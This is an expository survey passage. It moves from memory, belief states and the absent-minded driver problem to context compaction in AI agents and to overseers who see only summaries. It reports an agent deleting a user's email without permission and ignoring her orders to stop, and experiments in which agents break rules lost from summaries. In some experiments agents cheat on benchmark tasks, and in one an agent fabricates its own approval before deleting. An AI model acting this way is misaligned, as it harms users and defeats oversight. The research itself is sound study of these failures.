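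In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) gets a more specific result by fixing a set of tests. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and an event that may follow, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen. The agent's regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it fails to achieve.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening after one history and a 10% chance after another. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet on the event with the same probability, b, after both. Its success rates are 0.1 + 0.8b after the first and 0.9 − 0.8b after the second. These average 0.5 for every b. The best possible rate is 0.9 in both cases, so the agent's average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44%.

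In general, an evaluator draws pairs of histories and tests at random. Let f be the fraction of draws in which the agent's memory merges the two histories although the event's probability is at least ½ + m after one and at most ½ − m after the other. Nayebi proves that

average regret ≥ f × 2m / (1 + 2m)

With m = 0.4 and f = 0.1, regret is at least 4.4%. An agent with lower regret cannot be merging histories in a tenth of the draws. The theorem also holds for agents that make mistakes or act at random.

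This depends on the tests. If almost every event in them is likely, an agent can do well by always betting that the event will happen, much as the operator can avoid accidents by always shutting down. Nayebi therefore assumes for some of the results that the tests include enough likely and unlikely events. Even perfect bets show only whether an event is more likely than not. To recover its probability, the evaluator must have the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds.

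An agent can drop a distinction that the tests never use without lowering its score, and dropping one that they rarely use may lower it only slightly. If dangerous histories like 40 and 100 appear in one draw in a thousand, merging them with safe ones guarantees a regret of only about 0.04% when m = 0.4. An agent could confuse dangerous and safe histories every time and still have an almost perfect average score.

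## Can memory, chance or a further look recover a lost distinction?

An agent whose latest reading fits two states may still be able to tell them apart from its history. Allen and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze where the agent sees only the colour of its current square. The starting square is blue or red, while the corridor and the junction at its end always look the same. The goal is up from the junction after a blue start and down after a red one. The agent can't tell which state it is in from the junction's colour alone, but it can if it remembers the colour of the starting square.

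The simplest memory is a window that holds the last few observations. If the corridor is five squares long, the window has to reach back six observations, and a window of that length fails in a longer corridor. A single bit that records the starting colour works for any length. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that an agent with a limited memory is equivalent to one without memory in a world whose state includes the contents of the memory. The bit turns "junction" into two readings, "junction, blue" and "junction, red".

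An agent can also learn what to store. In *Learning What to Memorize* (Demir, 2021), the agent either stores or skips each observation, and storing one when the memory is full pushes out the oldest. The agent receives a small penalty, which is lower when its memory holds rare observations. If the memory has room for only one observation, the penalty is proportional to how often that observation occurs. In the five-square maze, "blue" makes up about 7% of observations and "corridor" 71%, so the penalty for keeping "blue" is about a tenth of that for keeping "corridor". A rare observation can be irrelevant, such as a camera flicker, but the agent can still learn from the task's own rewards to drop it. AI agents that shorten their own text history also have to choose what to keep.

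### Updating the odds with a second reading

Many histories don't settle which state is the actual one but do shift the odds. Suppose the operator of the two tanks can wait ten minutes before deciding whether to run the plant. Evaporation rises steeply with temperature, so the average is more likely to fall if one tank is at 100 °C. Say it falls to 68 with probability 0.8 if the tanks are at 40 and 100, and with probability 0.2 in either harmless state. The danger itself stays the same. If the panel shows 68 after the wait, the probability of danger rises from 0.05 to

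(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 = 0.17

If the panel still shows 70, the probability falls to 0.01/0.77, or 0.013. Shutting down is the better choice when the probability is above 0.1, so the operator shuts down at 68 and runs at 70. This lowers the average cost from 5 to 3.3.

The later reading can change the odds of each state, unlike the original reading of 70, because the states develop differently. If the average were equally likely to fall in every state, the operator would learn nothing about the state by waiting.

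### Approximate information states

A belief state can contain more than the agent needs, and calculating it requires a model of the world. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, define a more general kind of summary, called an information state. A summary of the history is an information state if, for any action the agent takes, it predicts the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. An agent can do as well with an information state as with its full history.

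The belief state is always an information state, but a much smaller one may exist. For example, a machine may wear out unseen. At each step its owner can run it or pay to inspect it, and after an inspection can repair or replace it. The owner needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, and how long ago that was. A summary can also ignore anything that has no effect on rewards, however unpredictable it is.

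In an approximate information state, the predictions may be slightly wrong. For every history and action, the predicted reward is within ε of the true expectation, and the predicted probabilities of the next summary are within δ of the true ones. There are several ways to measure δ. If it is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound for T decisions works out as

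loss ≤ 2Tε + ½T(T − 1)δ

If ε and δ are both 0.01, an agent that makes ten decisions loses at most 0.65 out of a possible 10. With 100 decisions, the limit is 51.5 out of 100. The second term grows with the square of T because an error about the next summary can affect every later reward.

The bound compares the agent with the best policy based on its full history, not with someone who knows the state. In the plant, the reading "70" is a perfect information state for a single decision, since the operator's history contains nothing else. Both errors are zero, yet the irreducible regret is still 4.5. But the conditions apply to every history, including rare ones, so a summary that merges a rare dangerous history with safe ones needs a large ε or δ. In Nayebi's tests, such a summary would barely lower the agent's average score.

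### The cost of exact planning

An agent with two actions and two observations has about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps. A belief state avoids storing them, but it can be enormous too. Allen and colleagues tested agents on a version of the game Battleship with about 2¹⁰⁰ states, so an exact belief state would need about 10³⁰ probabilities.

According to Subramanian and colleagues, finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the worst case, exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. Practical planners therefore compute an approximate answer from a sample of belief states.

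Planning is still hard without memory. Demir cites a 1994 result by Littman that finding the best policy that uses no memory is NP-hard. Even with four actions and ten observations, there are about a million fixed rules to compare.

### When chance helps

In a single decision, choosing at random cannot beat the action with the lowest expected loss. Choosing at random can help when the same summary comes up repeatedly, because a fixed rule would take the same action every time.

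*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives an example in which all states look the same. The smallest version has two states and two actions. Action 1 is right in state 1, and action 2 is right in state 2. The right action earns 1 and moves the system to a random state, while the wrong one loses 1 and leaves the system where it is.

| Agent | Average reward per step |
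|---|---|
| Always takes the same action | −1 |
| Tosses a coin at each step | 0 |
| Remembers its last action and takes the other one | ⅓ |
| Sees the state | 1 |

An agent that always takes the same action eventually reaches the state where that action is wrong, and stays there. Choosing the action by coin toss gets it out. Alternating between the two actions is better, because after a wrong action the other one is certain to be right.

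Montúfar and colleagues credit Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) with showing that, among policies without memory, random ones can do much better than fixed ones, and that policies with memory can do much better than either. In Montúfar and colleagues' maze example, the agent senses only the walls around it, and two cells that look alike require moves in different directions. Every fixed policy sends the agent round in a loop, so the best policy without memory chooses between east and west at random.

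Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, prove that if at most k states can produce a reading, some optimal memoryless policy randomizes among at most k actions after that reading. Starting from any policy, a designer can shift probability between actions until at most k remain, without lowering the value of any state. A reading that identifies the state therefore needs no randomness. In one example with three actions and two merged states, the best policy mixes exactly two actions, so the bound cannot be lower in general.

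The actions in the mix may not be best in any of the merged states. If the best action in one state is disastrous in another, an agent without memory may do better with a mediocre action that is tolerable in both.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning a trip home along a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

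A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who never leaves gets 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = ⅔, where it is 4/3. A coin toss gives 1.25. A driver who could make a mark when passing the first exit would get 4 every time, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids.

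Chance helps here because the driver may face the same choice twice on one trip without knowing it, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Following work by Isbell in 1957, they prove that without absentmindedness some fixed rule is always at least as good as any random one. Ordinary forgetting does not make chance useful, so an operator who has forgotten the morning's readings and has one decision to make in the afternoon gains nothing by tossing a coin. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that such models suit AI agents, because it is clear what an agent will and will not remember.

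The dispute concerns what the driver should think when he reaches an exit. He is certain to reach the first exit and has a ⅔ chance of reaching the second, so it seems natural for him to assign a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders his plan and picks a new probability q of continuing, which he will use at this exit and at any later one. His expected payoff is

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q)

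This is highest at q = ⅓, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to ⅔. He has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed, yet he wants to change the plan. But a driver who followed the new plan from the start would get only 1 on average.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. In their view, a driver at an exit controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he continues, he gets 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so his expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first exit or 4 at the second, so his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. Their companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*,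 repeats that the decision that is optimal in advance is also optimal on the road.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, find these assumptions plausible but not the only reasonable ones. They ask why a driver should treat a change of action as a one-time event that has no bearing on what he will do at the next exit, when the circumstances there will be identical. They also discuss an approach, described by Lipman, in which the driver assumes he will later make the same choice he makes now. Under that assumption, the only plan he would never want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9.

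| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff before the trip | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 1 | Revising the original plan at an exit |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | The plan that survives revision under Lipman's assumption |
| ½ | 1.25 | Tossing a coin |
| ⅔ | 1.33 | The best plan made in advance |
| 1 | 1 | The best fixed rule |

Four of the replies in Piccione and Rubinstein's survey, including the one by Aumann and colleagues, reach ⅔ by different arguments. The disagreement matters less to an engineer who programs a controller once and does not let it revise its policy. The engineer is in the same position as the driver before the trip, and nobody in the dispute proposes a better figure than ⅔ for that stage.

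### When a further look is worth its price

Taking a further look is much better than making even a good guess. Suppose the operator of the two tanks can send someone to read a gauge on one of them. That one reading is enough to work out both levels, because the panel already shows the average. If the average is 70 and one tank is at 40, the other must be at 100.

When the probability of danger is 0.05, the check reduces the average cost of the decision from 5 to 0.5, so it is worth up to 4.5. If it costs 2, the operator should pay for it. The table shows how the check's value changes with the probability of danger.

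| Probability of danger | Best action without a check | Value of a check | Best plan if a check costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | run | 1.2 | run without checking |
| 0.05 | run | 4.5 | check |
| 0.17 | shut down | 8.3 | check |
| 0.90 | shut down | 1.0 | shut down without checking |

At this price, the check is worth making whenever the probability of danger is between about 0.022 and 0.8. Outside that range, the operator is already sure enough to act without it, because the result is too unlikely to change the decision, or would save too little by changing it, to justify the price.

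The operator can also wait before deciding whether to pay for a check. Checking immediately brings the average cost to 2.5, including the price of the check. If the operator instead waits ten minutes and sends someone only if the average on the panel has fallen to 68, which happens 23% of the time, the average cost is 1.86. Of this, 1.00 comes from accidents when the panel still shows 70, 0.46 from checks and 0.40 from shutdowns. Waiting is therefore worth up to 0.64 per decision to an operator who can also pay for a check.

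A check is worth more if it informs several decisions. If the tanks stay as they are for three runs, and the operator learns of any losses only afterwards, a single check saves up to 13.5. An operator who considers only the next run would check too rarely. Checking also requires a gauge to read, so the plant with a single probe in a mixing pipe would need a new sensor.

### How an agent can discover that its summary merges states

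The operator knows that a reading of 70 can mean three different things. A learning program may not have this information, but it can search its own records for signs that the reading has more than one meaning.

McCallum's utile-distinction test, from the 1990s, looks for details that help to predict reward. The program takes all the occasions when it had the same summary and took the same action, and sorts them by a further detail, such as the previous reading. It then compares the rewards that followed, and splits the summary in two if they differ by more than chance would explain. In the plant, about 17 in 100 runs would end in an accident after the average had fallen, compared with about 1 in 100 after it had stayed at 70. A hundred runs of each kind would usually show the difference, but ten would not. The test would never separate 70 and 70 from 65 and 75, because the difference has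 no effect on costs.

In *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, Jodogne and Piater (2007) adapted McCallum's approach to camera images. Their program starts by treating all images as the same. Whenever its record of rewards suggests that a class of images merges different situations, it finds a visual feature that separates them and splits the class. Some splits can later prove useless, so they added a step that recombines classes with similar properties. This gave the program more data for each class and improved its policies.

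Allen and colleagues' test, the lambda discrepancy, measures the gap between two estimates of the same value, one from one-step learning and one from complete outcomes. It doesn't need a list of candidate details. In the Tiger problem, the gap is 4.5 at each door. If the observations are Markov, the two estimates agree for every policy. Allen and colleagues prove that if the estimates disagree under any policy, they disagree under almost all policies, so an agent doesn't have to search for one that exposes the problem.

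The discrepancy shows that the agent needs a memory but not what to put in it. Allen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks with memory to minimize the discrepancy while also learning the task. They tested the method on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two versions of a task in which a robot samples rocks. On all four, these networks did better than the same kind of network trained without the extra objective. On the larger rock task, the networks without it learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

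Allen and colleagues use a task called Parity Check to show that their test can miss a need for memory. The agent sees two colours in succession, then has to go up if they belong to the same family, such as red and pink, and down if they don't. Each observation alone has an expected reward of zero under every policy, so the two estimates agree even though the agent needs to remember the colours. A reward test that considered one remembered colour at a time would also miss the problem. They found that adding one bit of memory with randomly chosen rules almost always made the two estimates differ.

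More memory does not help if the agent observes no difference between the merged states before it acts. Suppose the panel always shows 70, and the tanks' temperatures on each occasion are independent of everything earlier. Accidents follow 5% of runs, and nothing in the record predicts which ones. The utile-distinction test then gives no reason to split a state. The lambda discrepancy is also zero, because the merged states always occur in the same proportions, and Allen and colleagues show that such a process is equivalent to one without hidden states.

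The record at least includes the accidents. If the program's measure of cost left them out, neither test could detect even how often they happen. But a different plant, where accidents happen at random in 5% of runs whatever the temperatures, would produce exactly the same record. No analysis of the record can tell the two plants apart, although a gauge on one tank would save 4.5 per decision in the first plant and nothing in the second. To find out which plant they have, the owners need evidence from outside the record, such as the plant's drawings or a thermometer in one of the tanks.

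## What do AI agents lose when they summarise their own history?

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, posted that an AI agent had started deleting email from her inbox without permission (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a user's computer. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

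*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that the software had to replace the earlier part of the session with a summary, which lost her instruction. She sent three orders to stop from her phone within about two minutes, but the agent carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it.

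Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete emails. Both rely on Yue's account of the cause. A lost instruction would explain why the deletions began, but not why the agent ignored the later orders to stop.

### How compaction works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent program has to send it the session so far every time. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that most popular agents use:

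1. The program sends the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and the history of the session.
2. The model replies and may request actions, such as reading a file or deleting an email.
3. The program carries out the actions, adds the results to the history and returns to step 1.
4. When a reply requests no action, the program shows it to the user and waits for the next message.

A single request can take dozens of rounds, and each one adds to the history. When the history nears the limit of the context window, for example at 95%, the program compacts it. Usually it has the model summarise the session, then sends the summary in place of the old history. The next compaction works from text that includes this summary instead of the history it replaced, so a detail missing from the summary stays missing unless it appears again in a message or a file.

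In this loop, the program accepts new messages from the user only at step 4. If OpenClaw worked this way, Yue's orders to stop may not have reached the model while it was still deleting.

Summaries are much shorter than the histories they replace. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind the survey of world models) found that compaction shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The summaries were about the same length when the histories had only 10,000 tokens.

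### Why a missing rule leaves no trace

Suppose a user asks an agent to help clear out an inbox in each of two sessions, but in only one says to wait for approval before deleting anything. If the agent summarises both sessions as "The user is clearing out promotional email and 200 messages remain", the summary omits that instruction. The model then receives the same input in both sessions and is equally likely to delete messages.

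The agent could still act sensibly by considering how often such rules exist. Suppose that 5% of the sessions with this summary included a request to wait, and that we assign a loss of 100 to an unauthorised deletion and 1 to an unnecessary question. Deleting at once gives an average loss of 5 and asking first gives 0.95, so the agent should always ask. The 0.95 is the irreducible regret, since an agent that could still see any such request would ask only when there was one. With these losses, asking is better whenever the chance of a forgotten request is above about 1%.

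### The summary comes before the question

An agent has to write its summary before it knows what it will need. Tirmazi and colleagues describe this as a game in which a program compresses information into a message of at most B bits. The model then receives a question, chosen by someone who has not seen the message, and has to answer it from the message alone.

Summarising an agent's history is equivalent to a problem computer scientists already study, called one-way communication. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it that Alice doesn't know. She sends him one message, and he uses it to answer. Alice's method of writing the message is a method of compaction, and Bob's method of answering corresponds to the model that reads the summary. Any pair of methods that solves one problem also solves the other, with the same message length and the same errors. The shortest summary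 that allows a given error rate is therefore the same length as the shortest message Alice could send for that error rate, and known results about one-way communication apply to AI agents.

Suppose a user goes through 400 emails and tells the agent whether it may delete each one. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. If two sets produced the same summary, they would still differ on at least one email, and the agent would be wrong about that email in one of the two cases. To avoid every mistake, the agent therefore needs a separate summary for each set, which takes 400 bits. If it knew in advance which email would come up, it would need only one bit.

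Tirmazi and colleagues describe a case where the summary needs much more space. An agent records which outside packages a software project uses, and the user later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. The list could name any existing package, so the summary has to identify every package the project uses, which takes about as much space as storing the names uncompressed.

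Some agents shorten their history by deleting parts of it instead of summarising it, which can take more space for the same accuracy. If a session may have mentioned any of 1,024 known items, a summary can record which ones it mentioned in 1,024 bits, one for each known item. A program that can only keep or delete the items themselves needs up to 10,240 bits.

The theorem is about how much space a summary needs, and a language model may be unable to write or read the most efficient summary. It covers a single compaction, but further compactions can only lose more. It also doesn't explain why Yue's instruction was lost, since the instruction was one short sentence and would have fitted into almost any summary. A summariser can drop a rule it has room for, because what it keeps depends on its objective.

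### A compaction service against a Bloom filter

Tirmazi and colleagues used the theory to test a compaction service that Anthropic offers to developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. They gave it a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and explained in the prompt that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list, and ran the whole test three times.

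For comparison they used a Bloom filter, a standard way to store a set compactly in a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program uses several fixed functions to convert it into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check whether an item is in the set, the program looks at the bits in that item's positions. If any of them is 0, the item was never added, and if they are all 1, it probably was.

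| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Full list, no compaction | 2% |
| Best possible summary of the same size | about 26% |
| Bloom filter of the same size | about 32% |
| Guessing | 50% |
| Anthropic's service, three runs | 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% |

The service did no better than guessing. Its summaries described the list in general terms, mentioning phishing addresses and pages about Montreal, with a note that the list could not be reproduced. They were also too short, at about 14,000 bits, or roughly one per address. A Bloom filter with ten bits per address, or 19 kilobytes in all, would be wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

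An arbitrary list is hard to summarise in prose, and Tirmazi and colleagues point out that another model, prompt or service might do better. The test gives little evidence about short rules, which are easy to write down.

### Deletions after compaction

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's report. Their agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not delete any until the user told it to. It had a working delete tool, and no software check blocked deletions. The inbox was about 157,000 tokens long, and the program compacted the history once, when the history passed 100,000 tokens.

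The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, using messages such as "Keep going" that gave no permission to delete.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

In 25 of the 100 sessions, the agent worked from a summary that kept the rule. It deleted email in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Each group of five sessions shared a summary, so the experiment has fewer than 100 independent trials, but the difference is large.

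A broader test covered 15 rules, such as drafting emails without sending them. The researchers inserted each rule into 50 long histories of ordinary chat, 50 of tool use and 50 of online research. They summarised the histories in eight ways, and another model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. On average, 17% did.

This average combines very different methods. Two of the eight don't use a language model to write summaries, and they kept almost none of the rules. Those two and four set-ups based on open models averaged about 6%. GPT-5.4-mini, tested with two prompts on longer histories, averaged about 50%. With one of those prompts, it kept 98% of the rules in research histories but 6.7% in chats.

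The chats were an especially hard test because each combined about 128 separate conversations, so Wang and colleagues also looked at 126 constraints that people had written in real requests to fix software. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, although this test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

Whether a summary kept a rule depended heavily on where the rule appeared in the session. In tool-use histories, one set-up kept 36% of the rules at the start of a session, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Users often state standing rules at the start, where they are most likely to be lost. Marking a rule as important raised retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison.

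### The summariser and the agent

The agent in the inbox experiment wrote its own summaries, so its failures could have come from poor summaries or from poor decisions afterwards. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) separates these two causes. In each test, an agent receives a rule, does some unrelated work and is then asked to do something that would break the rule. The rules include bans on emailing anyone outside the company and on making purchases above $100. A program checks whether the agent breaks the rule.

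Chen tested seven models on nine rules, with three attempts at each. When the rule was still in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of attempts. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reached 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

When the full 5,900-token history included a rule, GLM-5.1 never broke it. When Chen gave the model a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back, the rate returned to zero. At least for this model, the length of the history did not cause the violations.

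Three other models judged whether the summaries in 81 attempts after compaction still contained the rule. They found it in 18, and in those attempts the agent never broke it. In the other 63, the agent broke it 40% of the time. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time. The 40% and 47% come from different sets of attempts, but they are about as close as one would expect if losing a rule has the same effect as never having had it.

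Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as the purchase limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Training had already taught the models to refuse many requests that would break the general rules. A safety test that includes only such requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

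In the most informative experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table shows how often the agent broke one of the five organisation-specific rules in 15 attempts for each pair of models.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

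GLM had looked like the safest agent, but it broke the rules in more than half of its attempts when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The table suggests that both matter, but the summariser matters more. The violation rate varies from 9% to 60% with the summariser, averaged over agents, and from 29% to 55% with the agent, averaged over summarisers. Testing a model as an agent therefore reveals little about its safety in a product where a cheaper model writes the summaries.

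Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summaries, so the 30% is not an estimate for agents in everyday use. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### Why task scores hide the loss

Developers usually judge a compaction method by whether the agent still completes its task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that this can be misleading. They ran agents on three sets of hours-long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They varied when compaction took place, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

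Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, with similar results. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later.

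The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own version. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Some of this increase may reflect the mix of models, since the GPT models summarised their history more often than Opus and lost more rules each time.

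| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The summary prompt had included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. One of the researchers checked 110 of the summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the model that had counted the rules. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses are probably slightly larger.

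The scores stayed level because the agent could recover almost everything it needed for the task by rereading its code and notes, which were saved in files, after each compaction. But the rules were only in the original message. The score also depended on how many tests the finished program passed, not on whether the agent used the internet, so an agent that downloaded the original program could even score higher. As in Nayebi's tests of what agents must know, an agent can lose a distinction without affecting its score if the tests don't depend on it.

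In Salle and colleagues' runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, and the researchers did not find that losing the rules made agents cheat. They suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to leave rules out of their summaries, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it.

The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these requirements. They lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

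The 81% is much higher than the 17% that Wang and colleagues report. The real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of the summarisers in their study were smaller open models working on artificially combined histories. In addition, more than a third of the requirements in the real sessions described the product itself, and summaries tend to keep requirements of that kind. In both studies, instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

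Nobody has published a rate of loss for the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than the GPT models, which shows that better summaries are possible. Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries, but they could not separate this from the effects of training with larger windows. A larger window also delays compaction. At the highest setting, Opus compacted its history less than once per run on average.

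### Restating the rules

The simplest remedy is for the user to repeat the rule after compaction. In the inbox experiment, this cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

Restating also requires the user to know that a compaction has happened and to remember every rule that still applies. A user can instead repeat a rule throughout the session, which makes it more likely to survive. Wang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions and that it levelled off at about 30.

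Asking the summariser to keep the rules is less work but not reliable. When the researchers explicitly told it to preserve every constraint, retention in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

A program can also store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction. In the version by Wang and colleagues, a small language model reads each user message and adds any lasting rules to a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history. In a test with two possible answers, agents with the list chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% for agents with only the summary.

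Chen calls this approach pinning. The stored rule took up about 47 tokens, and none of the seven models broke it after compaction. The agents completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test, so they were not avoiding violations by refusing everything.

In chat histories, the small model that compiles the list missed 17% of the rules about which actions to take, a category that includes the most dangerous rules to lose. The model reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a company policy in a document that the agent opened. Chen's method works only for rules that someone has stated explicitly.

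Users may also change their rules, for example by saying "don't delete anything yet" and then "go ahead" an hour later. Wang and colleagues' method adds new rules to the list but has no step for removing old ones, so the agent could end up with an outdated prohibition next to a summary that records the user's approval.

Many agents already protect the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, from compaction. Chen found that violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, but rose by 50 points when it was in an ordinary message. Using the system message suits rules that a company knows in advance, but Yue gave her instruction during a session.

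### Saving the full history

Compaction removes text from the model's input, but the program can keep a complete copy on disk. The agent can then recover the lost distinction by reading that copy.

Salle and colleagues tested this by saving the history to a file before each compaction and including the file's location in the summary. This did not improve task scores for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not report whether it helped agents follow the rules. There is reason to doubt it, because a summary that omits a rule gives the agent no reason to search for one.

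The program could avoid this problem by writing a new summary from the full history for every question, so that each summary can focus on what its question needs. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate the cost for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000. At the July 2026 prices and speed of Claude Fable 5, each question would cost about $13, and writing the summary would take about 26 minutes. Searching the file for particular words would be much cheaper, but the agent would have to know what to search for.

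### Storing uncertain beliefs

Summaries can also record a guess as a fact. In an example from *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent calls an online service several times and gets no reply. The service may have failed permanently, or it may be temporarily limiting requests. If the agent's memory records only "the service failed", the agent stops using it and never finds out if it works again. The operator who always shuts down the two-tank plant has the same problem.

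Their method, BeliefMem, stores each possible explanation with its own probability. When new evidence supports an explanation, its probability rises from p to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the strength of the evidence, between 0 and 1. If "the service failed" starts at 0.5 and each timeout has a strength of 0.4, the probability rises to 0.70 after one more timeout and 0.82 after two. It can never go above 0.99, and it falls to 0.25 if new evidence supports a competing explanation. The agent sees all the explanations when it consults its memory, so it still has a reason to try the service again. BeliefMem had the best average results among the methods tested on two benchmarks, one with long conversations and one with simulated household tasks.

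The stored numbers are not a true belief state, because the probabilities of competing explanations don't have to add up to 1. The strength of each piece of evidence is also an estimate, and the formula treats every observation as independent. In the example, eight more timeouts would push the probability of "the service failed" to the 0.99 limit, even if all eight came from the same brief outage.

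The same idea could help with permissions. If an agent read in a summary that the user had probably not approved any deletions, it would have good reason to ask before deleting anything. But BeliefMem stores only the possibilities that the agent noticed and recorded, so it assigns no probability to a rule that the agent didn't record.

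## What do overseers miss when they see only a summary?

People and programs that oversee a machine or an AI agent usually work from a log, a dashboard or a report. If safe and unsafe states can produce the same report, the overseer will miss some unsafe states, raise false alarms, or both. Probability theory gives an exact limit on how well any alarm based on that report can perform.

### The limit on any alarm

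An alarm sounds for some summaries and stays silent for the rest. Its detection rate is the probability that it sounds in an unsafe state, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it sounds in a safe one. Let P₁(z) be the probability of summary z when the state is unsafe, P₀(z) its probability when the state is safe, and B the set of summaries for which the alarm sounds. Then

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ [P₁(z) − P₀(z)], summed over the summaries z in B

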